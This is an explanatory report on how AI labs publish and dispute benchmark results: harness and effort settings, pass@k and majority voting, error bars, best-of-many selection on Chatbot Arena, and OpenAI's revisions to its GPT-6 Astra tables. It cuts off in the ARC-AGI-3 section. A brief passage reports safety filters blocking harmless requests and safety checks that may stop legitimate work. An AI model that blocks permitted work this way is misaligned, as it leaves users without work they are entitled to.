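# How competing AI labs report capabilities, dispute each other's evidence, and what this does to safety commitments

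## What capability reports are and who relies on them

A capability report is any published account by an AI lab of what its model can do. Customers, investors, safety researchers, regulators and rival labs read these reports for different reasons. Most of the evidence in them comes from tests that the lab ran on its own model, and labs regularly dispute one another's numbers.

In a small dispute in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published different scores for the same model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, reports 77.9% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.1, and 75.4% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Two days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra. The results table in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra at 72.6% and Opus 5 at 70.2%, and the cell for Fable 5.1 is blank. A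 reader relying on that table alone would put OpenAI first, but one who compared Astra's score with the 77.9% Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 would put Anthropic first.

OpenAI said in a footnote that it had used the official settings for Claude, "not the modified tasks and modified grading" in Anthropic's document. Anthropic had described the same changes as repairs. It ran the August release of the test with the test authors' later fixes, and added its own fixes to task setup and grading scripts, which it had reported to those authors. OpenAI also restricted its row to the tasks that work without internet access. So the 5.2-point gap between the two scores for Opus 5 has at least two possible causes, and neither company published enough to show how much each contributed.

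### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading what the model does. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks. In each one, the model receives screenshots of a live computer desktop and replies with mouse and keyboard actions. The graders then check the outcome against a list of weighted checkpoints, and the model's credit for the task is the share of the total weight it earned. The "partial score" is the average credit over all tasks, and the "strict pass rate" is the percentage of tasks where the model met every checkpoint. Anthropic ran the whole test five times and averaged the results. Across those runs, Fable 5.1's partial score was 77.9% and its strict pass rate was 41.7%.

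The score also depends on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. In BenchCAD, a model writes code to reproduce a machine part from pictures, and a perfect match in shape scores 1. Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 when Anthropic gave it a workspace for running code and a tool for cropping images.

Scores also depend on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much computation a model spends thinking before it answers. More effort usually costs more. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at the highest effort and 68.0% at medium. OpenAI notes under its tables that its scores "are the maximum at any effort", so a customer who pays for less thinking may get worse results than the tables show.

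Some tasks have no single right answer, so a second AI model grades the responses. DRACO's developers found that changing the judge model can move scores on their benchmark for research reports by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, that a score belongs to one particular combination of model version, settings, harness and grading. Without a description of that combination, two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

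### The documents and their readers

A launch post is the announcement a lab publishes on its website when it releases a model. The lab writes it for prospective users, developers and journalists, and includes headline claims, praise from early customers, a table of scores and the price. OpenAI opened its Astra post by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Further down, it reported that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, below Fable 5.1's 65.7.

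Launch posts are a poor basis for comparing models, partly because labs choose different tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. They conclude that labs use benchmarks to present a story of progress that helps their market position. The counts show how little the labs' choices overlap, but the motive is the researchers' interpretation. A lab might also choose an unfamiliar test because its models already score near the maximum on familiar ones. Even when labs use the same test, they may not report the conditions. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the same week of September 2026. In *The Era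 of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) noted that the published numbers alone would rank Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at coding, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie did not believe this ranking and complained that labs publish such results with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools.

A system card is a technical document, released with a model, that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Its readers are specialists, including some at competing labs. For example, OpenAI cites Anthropic's card twice in its footnotes to the Astra post. Anthropic ran most of the tests in that card, but it also summarised work by outside testers such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The card's general section on capabilities begins on page 166, and most of the earlier pages cover weapons, hacking, misuse and the model's own behaviour.

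Anthropic also publishes risk reports, each of which covers all of its models, on a separate schedule from its model releases. A risk report explains how the models' abilities, the ways the models could cause catastrophe and the company's protections relate to one another. Each new system card then states how the new model changes that assessment. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions as of July 15.

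Outside evaluators test models developed by others, and their reports let readers compare several labs' models under the same conditions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that top Epoch's own index of benchmark scores.

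System cards descend from a much shorter form. Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards" in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people choosing between models could see how well each one worked for different groups of people, alongside the usual measures of accuracy. The proposed card had nine sections, including training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). Mitchell and colleagues filled in two examples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. Cards were meant to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Mitchell and colleagues recognised that a card's accuracy would depend on the integrity of whoever wrote it.

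Developers adopted model cards widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined some 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models, an early sign that documentation also works as promotion. By 2026 the cards for leading models ran to hundreds of pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, in April, had 245 pages. Its card for Claude Fable 5, in June, had 319, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer specialises in reading these documents and still skipped parts of this one. The weakness that Mitchell and colleagues saw in a two-page card remains in these longer ones, and fewer people can check a whole card.

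### One set of numbers, two uses

Customers use scores to choose a product. Investors use them to guess which company will win, and Forlini adds that topping a leaderboard helps a lab hire engineers and researchers. The stakes rose in 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on June 1, and OpenAI followed a week later. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that each saw listing first as a way to influence how investors would value the companies.

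Labs also use test results to decide how tightly to guard a model. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at different levels of dangerous capability. A capability threshold is a level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's handling of biological and chemical weapons shows how a company uses test results to decide on safeguards. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons of this kind. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Biology experts tried to plan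 attacks with the model and gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and chose to treat this one as if it had. It therefore applied filters that watch conversations in real time, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model. A model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists who could help to create a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this, again with some uncertainty. The test scores informed both decisions but did not settle them, so they depended on the judgment of Anthropic, which also bears the cost of the safeguards.

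Safeguards can make a model less useful. Anthropic's filters block some harmless requests, and Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 zero on any OSWorld 2.0 task in which the filters stepped in. OpenAI warned Astra's users that safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A lab therefore gains by overstating how useful its model is, and can gain by understating how dangerous it is. Yet the same skill may lie behind both findings. For example, OpenAI opens its post by presenting Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, as a mark of progress. Later in the post, it cites the same score when explaining why Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needs stronger safeguards.

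Announcing that a model is dangerous can also promote it. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was too capable at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, the governor of the Bank of England issued a public warning, and the European Commission met the company at least three times without obtaining access. Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*, notes that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after three years as a researcher, rejects the suspicion that such announcements are advertising. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote of the fears inside the labs, in a post that Forlini (2026) quotes in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*. Because Coxon also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, the post is good evidence that the staff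 are sincere, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular report of danger is accurate.

### Selective reporting, fabrication, error and noise

Selective reporting means publishing true results chosen or framed so that the overall impression is misleading. The clearest case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. According to a study by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT, summarised by The Decoder in 2025, the leaderboard let companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tested at least 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best score would on average have been about two standard deviations above the models' true level, even with every score reported accurately.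 Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's results by using an internal version of the model. Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results.

Fabrication, by contrast, means reporting a result that no test produced. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* calls outright fraud rare, and Epoch AI's work supports this. Epoch reran GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and compared its results with the labs' own. Meta had reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and Epoch measured 67%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 86.4% and 84.8%, and for xAI's Grok 4 they were 87.5% and 87%. None of these gaps exceeds one standard error. The comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per lab. An honest score on one test also guarantees little about another, since Llama 4 passed this check in the same year as the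 leaderboard affair.

Honest errors in capability reports tend to be mundane. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Fable 5, which had described a change to the BenchCAD grading that was not yet in place for the published runs. It also changed the summary's description of one risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. In April it had found within a day that its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview contained a quotation from a different model.

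Forlini noticed that OpenAI was changing the numbers in its Astra post after publication. OpenAI attributed the changes to measurement noise, the variation between repeated runs of a test, which it puts at a few percentage points for most evaluations. Astra's reported rate of hallucination, meaning false statements about its own abilities, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% on a mathematics benchmark and then rose to 83%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said that a lab can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so is "better for their marketing". OpenAI replied that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic, including one that raised Fable 5.1's score on a medical benchmark from 56.6% to 58.1%. Noise, corrections or the choice of favourable results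 could each explain the edits, and an outsider would need the record of every run to tell which did.

The OSWorld row is just as hard to classify. In the same post, OpenAI accepted BenchCAD scores for Claude that Anthropic had obtained with a modified test, and disclosed the modifications in a footnote, but it refused to accept such scores for OSWorld. Astra leads both rows as printed, which is what a rival would expect from selective reporting. But OSWorld had published its own results for Opus 5 on an official leaderboard, and preferring those is ordinary good practice. Fable 5.1 had also been out for only two days.

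Customers can compare models by trying them, but safety commitments depend more on trust in the reports. Some frameworks make a lab's duties depend on what its rivals do, and the lab learns much of that from the rivals' own reports. One view is that public accusations of misleading reporting weaken this trust, because a lab that expects its competitors to distort their results will also discount what they report about danger and restraint, and will hesitate to make commitments that depend on those reports. The opposing view is that competitors are the most expert and motivated checkers a report will have, so a lab that expects them to read its footnotes has good reason to get its numbers right.

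## How true scores can mislead

A rival who checks a capability report has to reconstruct which version of the model the lab tested, how many attempts and how much reasoning effort it allowed, which tasks it chose, and which competitors it included. Most of these choices are defensible, but several can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models. A lab can therefore publish only true numbers and still leave its readers with the wrong ranking.

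### Which version took the test

Labs keep several versions of a model at once, and customers may not get the one that was tested. Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case. In April 2025 Meta had a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena (now Arena) that ranks models by users' votes in head-to-head matchups. It ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version Meta released to the public gave shorter answers, without the emoji and expressive style that voters had seen. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the matchups so that people could compare the answers themselves.

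Meta had not hidden that there was a second version, since the name included the word "experimental". LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta denied the wider charge of boosting its scores, and its executive Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed outsiders' failure to reproduce the results to differences between cloud services (Particle.news, *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*).

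LeCun later contradicted that denial in a *Financial Times* interview, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes LeCun as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving Meta on poor terms to found a company, which is a reason for some caution. Suppose that one version of a model scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, and another scores 70% and 75%. A column listing 80% and 75% would contain two true scores, but neither version achieves both.

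Safety filters create a milder form of the same problem. When a filter stops Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the request may go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for this reason, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. In Anthropic's own testing on the coding test Frontier-Bench, Opus 4.8 also stood in whenever filters stopped Opus 5 or Fable 5, according to a footnote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company's July 2026 launch post. A customer would get the same mix of models, so the score describes the product fairly, but it is a poorer measure of the underlying model.

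### How many attempts count

Suppose that a model solves a task on 40% of its attempts. If it gets four attempts and needs only one success, it fails only when all four fail, which happens 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time. It therefore passes 87% of the time. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts and p is the chance of success on each:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An ordinary score from a single attempt is pass@1.

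Nobody knows p exactly, and the obvious remedy, putting the observed success rate into the formula, gives answers that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues proposed a better estimate in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They draw a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random choice of k attempts from the n would include at least one success:

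pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten attempts and four successes, pass@4 is 1 − 15/210, or 93%. The calculation assumes independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against applying it to the number of test cases a single program passes, because those are not separate attempts.

A reader cannot work out a model's pass@1 score from its pass@4 score alone. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, allowing four attempts raises its score from 40% to 87%. If it always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 40%. Whether pass@k is a sensible measure depends on the use. A programmer who can run automatic tests on four candidate programs benefits if one of them is good, but someone who asks for legal advice has no such test and must guess which of four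 answers to believe.

The number of attempts also matters when a lab reports that a model failed. In the Opus 5 post, Anthropic described a task in which the model had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it could not view directly. Opus 5 succeeded repeatedly, and no competing model with the same setup solved the task in five attempts. But a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

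With majority voting, the model works out the problem many times but submits one answer. In the version that labs label cons@64 (for "consensus"), the model answers the same question 64 times, which takes 64 times as much computation, and the most common answer counts. Consider again a model that is right 40% of the time. If its mistakes are scattered, with no single wrong answer above 10%, the right answer gets about 26 votes and the most common wrong answer about 6, so the vote is almost always correct. If the model makes one particular mistake half the time, that mistake gets about 32 votes, and the right answer wins only about one time in five. Whether voting helps or hurts therefore depends on how often the model repeats the same error.

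OpenAI used this method when it introduced its o1 model in 2024. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem on that year's AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong American high-school students. It scored 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when OpenAI re-ranked 1,000 answers to choose the best. OpenAI's charts showed the single-attempt scores as solid bars and the gain from voting as a shaded region.

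xAI drew a similar chart for Grok 3 in February 2025, and OpenAI's staff objected. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on the new year's AIME and stated in the text that this was a cons@64 result. The competing figure for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort was 86.6%, with one attempt per problem, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*. With one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 82%. So Grok 3 led by 6.7 points when xAI's model had 64 attempts and OpenAI's had one, and trailed by 9.3 points when both had one.

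An OpenAI employee pointed out that the chart had no 64-vote score for o3-mini. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the allegations "Completely Wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used". Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had used the same format. But as Data Phoenix explains, OpenAI had given the advantage of voting to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini still beat it on a single attempt, whereas xAI gave the advantage to the model it was promoting. xAI labelled the method and also reported the single-attempt scores, so it withheld nothing about Grok, but its chart still supported a ranking that a like-for-like comparison reversed.

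Google had done something similar in December 2023, when it launched Gemini Ultra against OpenAI's GPT-4. It advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Google had sampled 32 worked answers from Gemini Ultra and taken a vote when enough of them agreed, while GPT-4's older score came from a single answer after five example questions. Google labelled both methods in its launch table, and its technical report for Gemini gave each model's score under the other's method. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with OpenAI's method, below GPT-4, and GPT-4 scored 87.3% with Google's, below Gemini Ultra. Google said it used the 32-sample method because it got the highest accuracy from Gemini Ultra. That is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a poor basis for comparing it with a competitor tested differently.

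### Reasoning effort and the axes of a chart

Raising a model's reasoning effort is another way to use more computation to get a higher score, and the gain depends on the test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort and 88.3% at high effort. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, it scored 97.5% at both settings. According to R&D World, some early users found cases where more effort made the model's work worse. A lab that reports the best score at any effort is therefore choosing the highest-scoring setting separately for each test, and a customer who uses a single setting may not get all the reported scores.

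Anthropic's launch charts for Opus 5 deal with part of this problem. They plot performance against cost at different effort settings, which is more informative than a single maximum because customers can see what each improvement costs. Yet the choice of axis also affects which model appears to win. On the coding test CursorBench, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's peak score at half the cost per task. Fable 5 leads on a chart that shows only scores, but Opus 5 looks better on one that includes cost. Both charts would be accurate, but a customer with a fixed budget needs the one with cost, while a customer who will pay anything for a correct answer needs the one with only scores. Only the Frontier-Bench plot in Anthropic's post has a methods footnote, where the company discloses an internal run and an average over five attempts per task.

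Ratios can exaggerate a lead that starts from a low base. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3, a newer and much harder test. ARC Prize put Opus 5 at 30.2%, which implies that the runner-up scored about 10%. That was a real advance, but Opus 5 was still far short of a full score. A bar chart also exaggerates a lead when its vertical axis starts above zero. If two models score 75% and 78% and the axis starts at 70%, the bars are 5 and 8 units tall, so the second looks 60% taller than the first even though its score is only 4% higher.

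A lab also chooses which property of a model to plot. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which the model cannot look anything up, Opus 5 gained 7 points of accuracy while its hallucination rate rose 14 points, to 50%, according to R&D World. Both can rise together because a model that guesses more often instead of declining to answer will give more right answers and more wrong ones. A chart of accuracy alone would show only the improvement. The text of Anthropic's launch post mentions neither result.

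### Error bars and small sets of tasks

Even with every setting fixed, a benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and a different selection would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible ones. Miller, who works at Anthropic, complains that the industry prints the highest number in bold without testing whether the lead could be chance. The standard error is the usual size of the chance variation in a score. When each task is simply right or wrong, the formula is

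SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score and n is the number of tasks. For 500 tasks and a score of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 71.2% to 78.8%.

Comparing two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. If two independent runs each have a standard error of 1.9 points, the standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 1.9²), or 2.7 points. A lead then has to exceed about 5.4 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and many of the leads claimed at launch are smaller.

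When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and analysing the differences. This comparison is more precise because models tend to do badly on the same questions, and subtracting removes some of that shared variation. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in the example drops from 2.7 points to 1.9. But an outsider who has only a table of averages can't use this method, because it requires the results for each question, or at least the correlation.

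Errors can also be larger than the simple formula gives. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may lose several marks. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error for one Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Repeating the test reduces the error only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, averaging five attempts per task cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by 53%. More attempts could not cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

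A score from a small subset of tasks can mislead, as a 2026 complaint about Claude Opus 4.6 shows. Critics thought Anthropic had weakened the model because its score on a test called BridgeBench had fallen from 87.6%. According to BeInCrypto, the earlier score came from six tasks and the retest used 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen only to 85.4%, mostly because of one extra fabrication in one task. The change of tasks hurt the lab here, but a lab could also raise its score by dropping tasks on which its model does badly. It may also have a good reason to drop some. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that it had left the internet tasks out of its OSWorld 2.0 row, but readers cannot calculate what Astra would have scored with them.

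### Picking the best of many

Chance variation becomes a bias when a lab tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, and the bias grows with the number of versions. If the versions are equally good and their scores vary normally, the highest of two scores is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true score, the highest of ten is 1.54 above, and the highest of 27 is about 2.0 above. With the standard error of 1.9 points from the earlier example, the published score for a model with a true score of 75% would average about 78% with ten versions and 79% with 27.

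In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena and counted the 27 private Meta variants tested before Llama 4's release. They found 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for vision, and ten Google variants on the main one. Their most direct evidence came from an experiment with two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different candidates for a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study began when they noticed that Arena was showing their model to voters less often than proprietary ones.

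Arena disputed the size of the effect. It said that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, and that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in their simulation. Arena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer could submit as many variants as its system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

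Both sides are right about the identical copies. Chance can produce a 17-point difference between them, and a developer who could publish only the higher score would benefit. They disagree about the size of the gain because they made different assumptions about the variants. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Those figures cannot describe the same simulation, since the first requires scores to vary with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The intervals from their real experiment imply a standard error of only about 11 points. With that error, the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 22 points before new votes gradually removed the advantage. Chance alone therefore cannot explain a gain of 100 points, which would require real differences in how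 much voters liked the variants.

Arena considers that second kind of gain useful because it helps developers find their best model. This is a fair defence when the public gets the winning variant. Arena first replied to the study that it published scores only for models that developers went on to release. Willison found this inadequate, since a company could still submit dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants in private, but a score earned before release stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers who show a model early must also confirm in writing that they will release the same one. New votes correct lucky scores on a leaderboard like this, but fixed benchmarks have no equivalent, so a lucky result in a launch post stays there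 until someone reruns the test.

### Choosing the rows and the rivals

Leaving out whole benchmarks misleads readers more than picking among lucky runs. Suppose two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks, and each is equally likely to come first on any of them. If one lab chooses five benchmarks in advance, it has a 3% chance (1 in 32) of leading on all five. If it chooses the five after seeing all ten results, the chance rises to 62%, because it needs to have led on any five of the ten.

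Labs do not omit every comparison they lose. xAI's Grok 3 table, for example, included a row for SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, on which Google's Gemini 2.0 beat Grok 3 by 44.3% to 43.6%. That row is evidence that xAI did not simply drop every unfavorable result, but readers cannot tell from it how many other rows xAI considered.

The scores a lab lists for its competitors raise a different problem, because the lab often copies them from elsewhere. In September 2026 four labs' launch scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE were 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Marie traced the tables behind such figures and found that they combined results from different sources. Google and Meta stated in their methodology notes that they had taken competitors' results from public leaderboards or from the developers themselves.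 OpenAI's table listed four Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores that Anthropic had already published, in the same order, and added one of Google's figures. Marie sees nothing improper in quoting a published score, and doing so may even be fairer than testing a competitor's model with an unfamiliar setup. But Marie objects when a lab tunes the test for its new model and then compares that model with older or lower-effort results for everyone else.

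The copied figures can differ a lot depending on where they come from. Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, which tests whether models can complete business tasks, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's, but a reader who took one model's score from each table could put Opus 5 ahead by 50.3% to 19.6%, or Sol ahead by 46.7% to 26.9%. Marie suggests the discrepancies could come from differences in the benchmark's version, the tools, the budget, the scoring or the harness, which the next section covers.

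### Revisions after publication

A lab can also change its numbers after readers have seen them. OpenAI published its Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and republished it that afternoon. It told Forlini first that a software bug had caused the delay, then that an internet outage had, and finally that it could not disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. Forlini compared archived snapshots of the page with the version online on the evening of September 4. A dash in the table means that Forlini reports no further change.

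| Test | Model | First snapshots | Changed to | Changed again to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | – |
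| Coding | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | – |
| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | – |
| HealthBench Professional | Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | – |

The page still listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% in a snapshot from 3:11 p.m., but listed 2% by 5:20 p.m., when most readers could finally open it. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in an advance draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post. OpenAI said adjustments between a draft and a final version are normal.

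Some of these changes altered the comparison considerably. Astra's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then settled at 14.6. The change in hallucination rates briefly turned a threefold improvement over Sol into nearly a fivefold one.

Other changes worked against OpenAI's interest in promoting Astra. The two Anthropic models' scores on the health benchmark rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Raising Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5% made Astra's progress over its predecessor look smaller. OpenAI later said it was considering a return to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that customers could not buy. It also reversed the change to Astra's hallucination rate, which had been the most flattering one.

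OpenAI attributed the changes to noise of a few percentage points and to fixes. The mathematics scores allow a rough check of whether noise could be responsible. All of them match whole numbers of problems out of 41: 40 for Astra, 34 or 33 for Sol, and 36, then 32, then 34 for Fable 5.1. If the test did have 41 problems, each was worth 2.4 points, and Fable's fall of almost ten points amounted to four problems. On a test this small, the difference between two runs could have a standard error of up to about 8 points, so noise could explain the fall. Noise would be a less likely explanation if Fable reliably solved most of the problems and reliably failed the others, because repeated runs would then agree more closely. The two figures may also have come from different sources, since Forlini notes that labs usually take competitors' scores from published leaderboards.

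Readers cannot make even this rough calculation for the hallucination rate. Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers who suspected that marketing played a part, complained that OpenAI's system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is large or trivial. Together, the revisions do not look like a consistent effort to favour Astra. OpenAI's failure to mark them on the page is harder to defend, because a customer who read the post at 6 p.m. had no reason to suspect the figures had been different at 3 p.m.

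### What a reader can detect

A careful reader can catch some of these choices from the published page alone. The label "cons@64" revealed the mismatch in xAI's comparison, and Google also labelled its two methods. An axis that starts at 70%, an empty cell and a footnote about a fallback model are visible too. If the lab states the number of tasks, anyone can estimate the standard error with the formula above.

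Readers can detect other choices only by checking outside records. Marie had to compare several companies' tables to recognise the copied scores, and Forlini needed an internet archive to find OpenAI's edits. People noticed the mismatch between Meta's two Llama 4 models because they could use the public one and compare its style with that of the leaderboard version. These checks don't require access to a lab, but they take time and some expertise, and competitors have more of both than most customers do.

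Only the lab knows how many times it ran a test, which results it discarded, which settings it tried before choosing the ones it reported, and how much more work it put into its own model's setup than into a competitor's. It also knows whether it chose the tasks and benchmarks before or after seeing the scores. These are the choices behind best-of-many selection, and readers can't see them in the final score. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 variants only because Meta had tested them on a public website instead of its own servers.

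## The ARC-AGI-3 dispute over test conditions

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, understated what OpenAI's newest model could do. The company objected to the harness but not to the games. Five weeks later ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, announced that it would report results from two harnesses instead of one.

### What the games test and how ARC Prize scores them

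Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player presses a key, undoes a move or clicks on a cell, and then sees what changed. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to infer both by experimenting and then plan how to win. The designers kept out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. ARC Prize describes the design in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen it before. When the benchmark launched in March, the best AI model scored 0.5%.

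The score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions used by a typical human, h, which is roughly the median among the testers who finished that level. If the model finishes in a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

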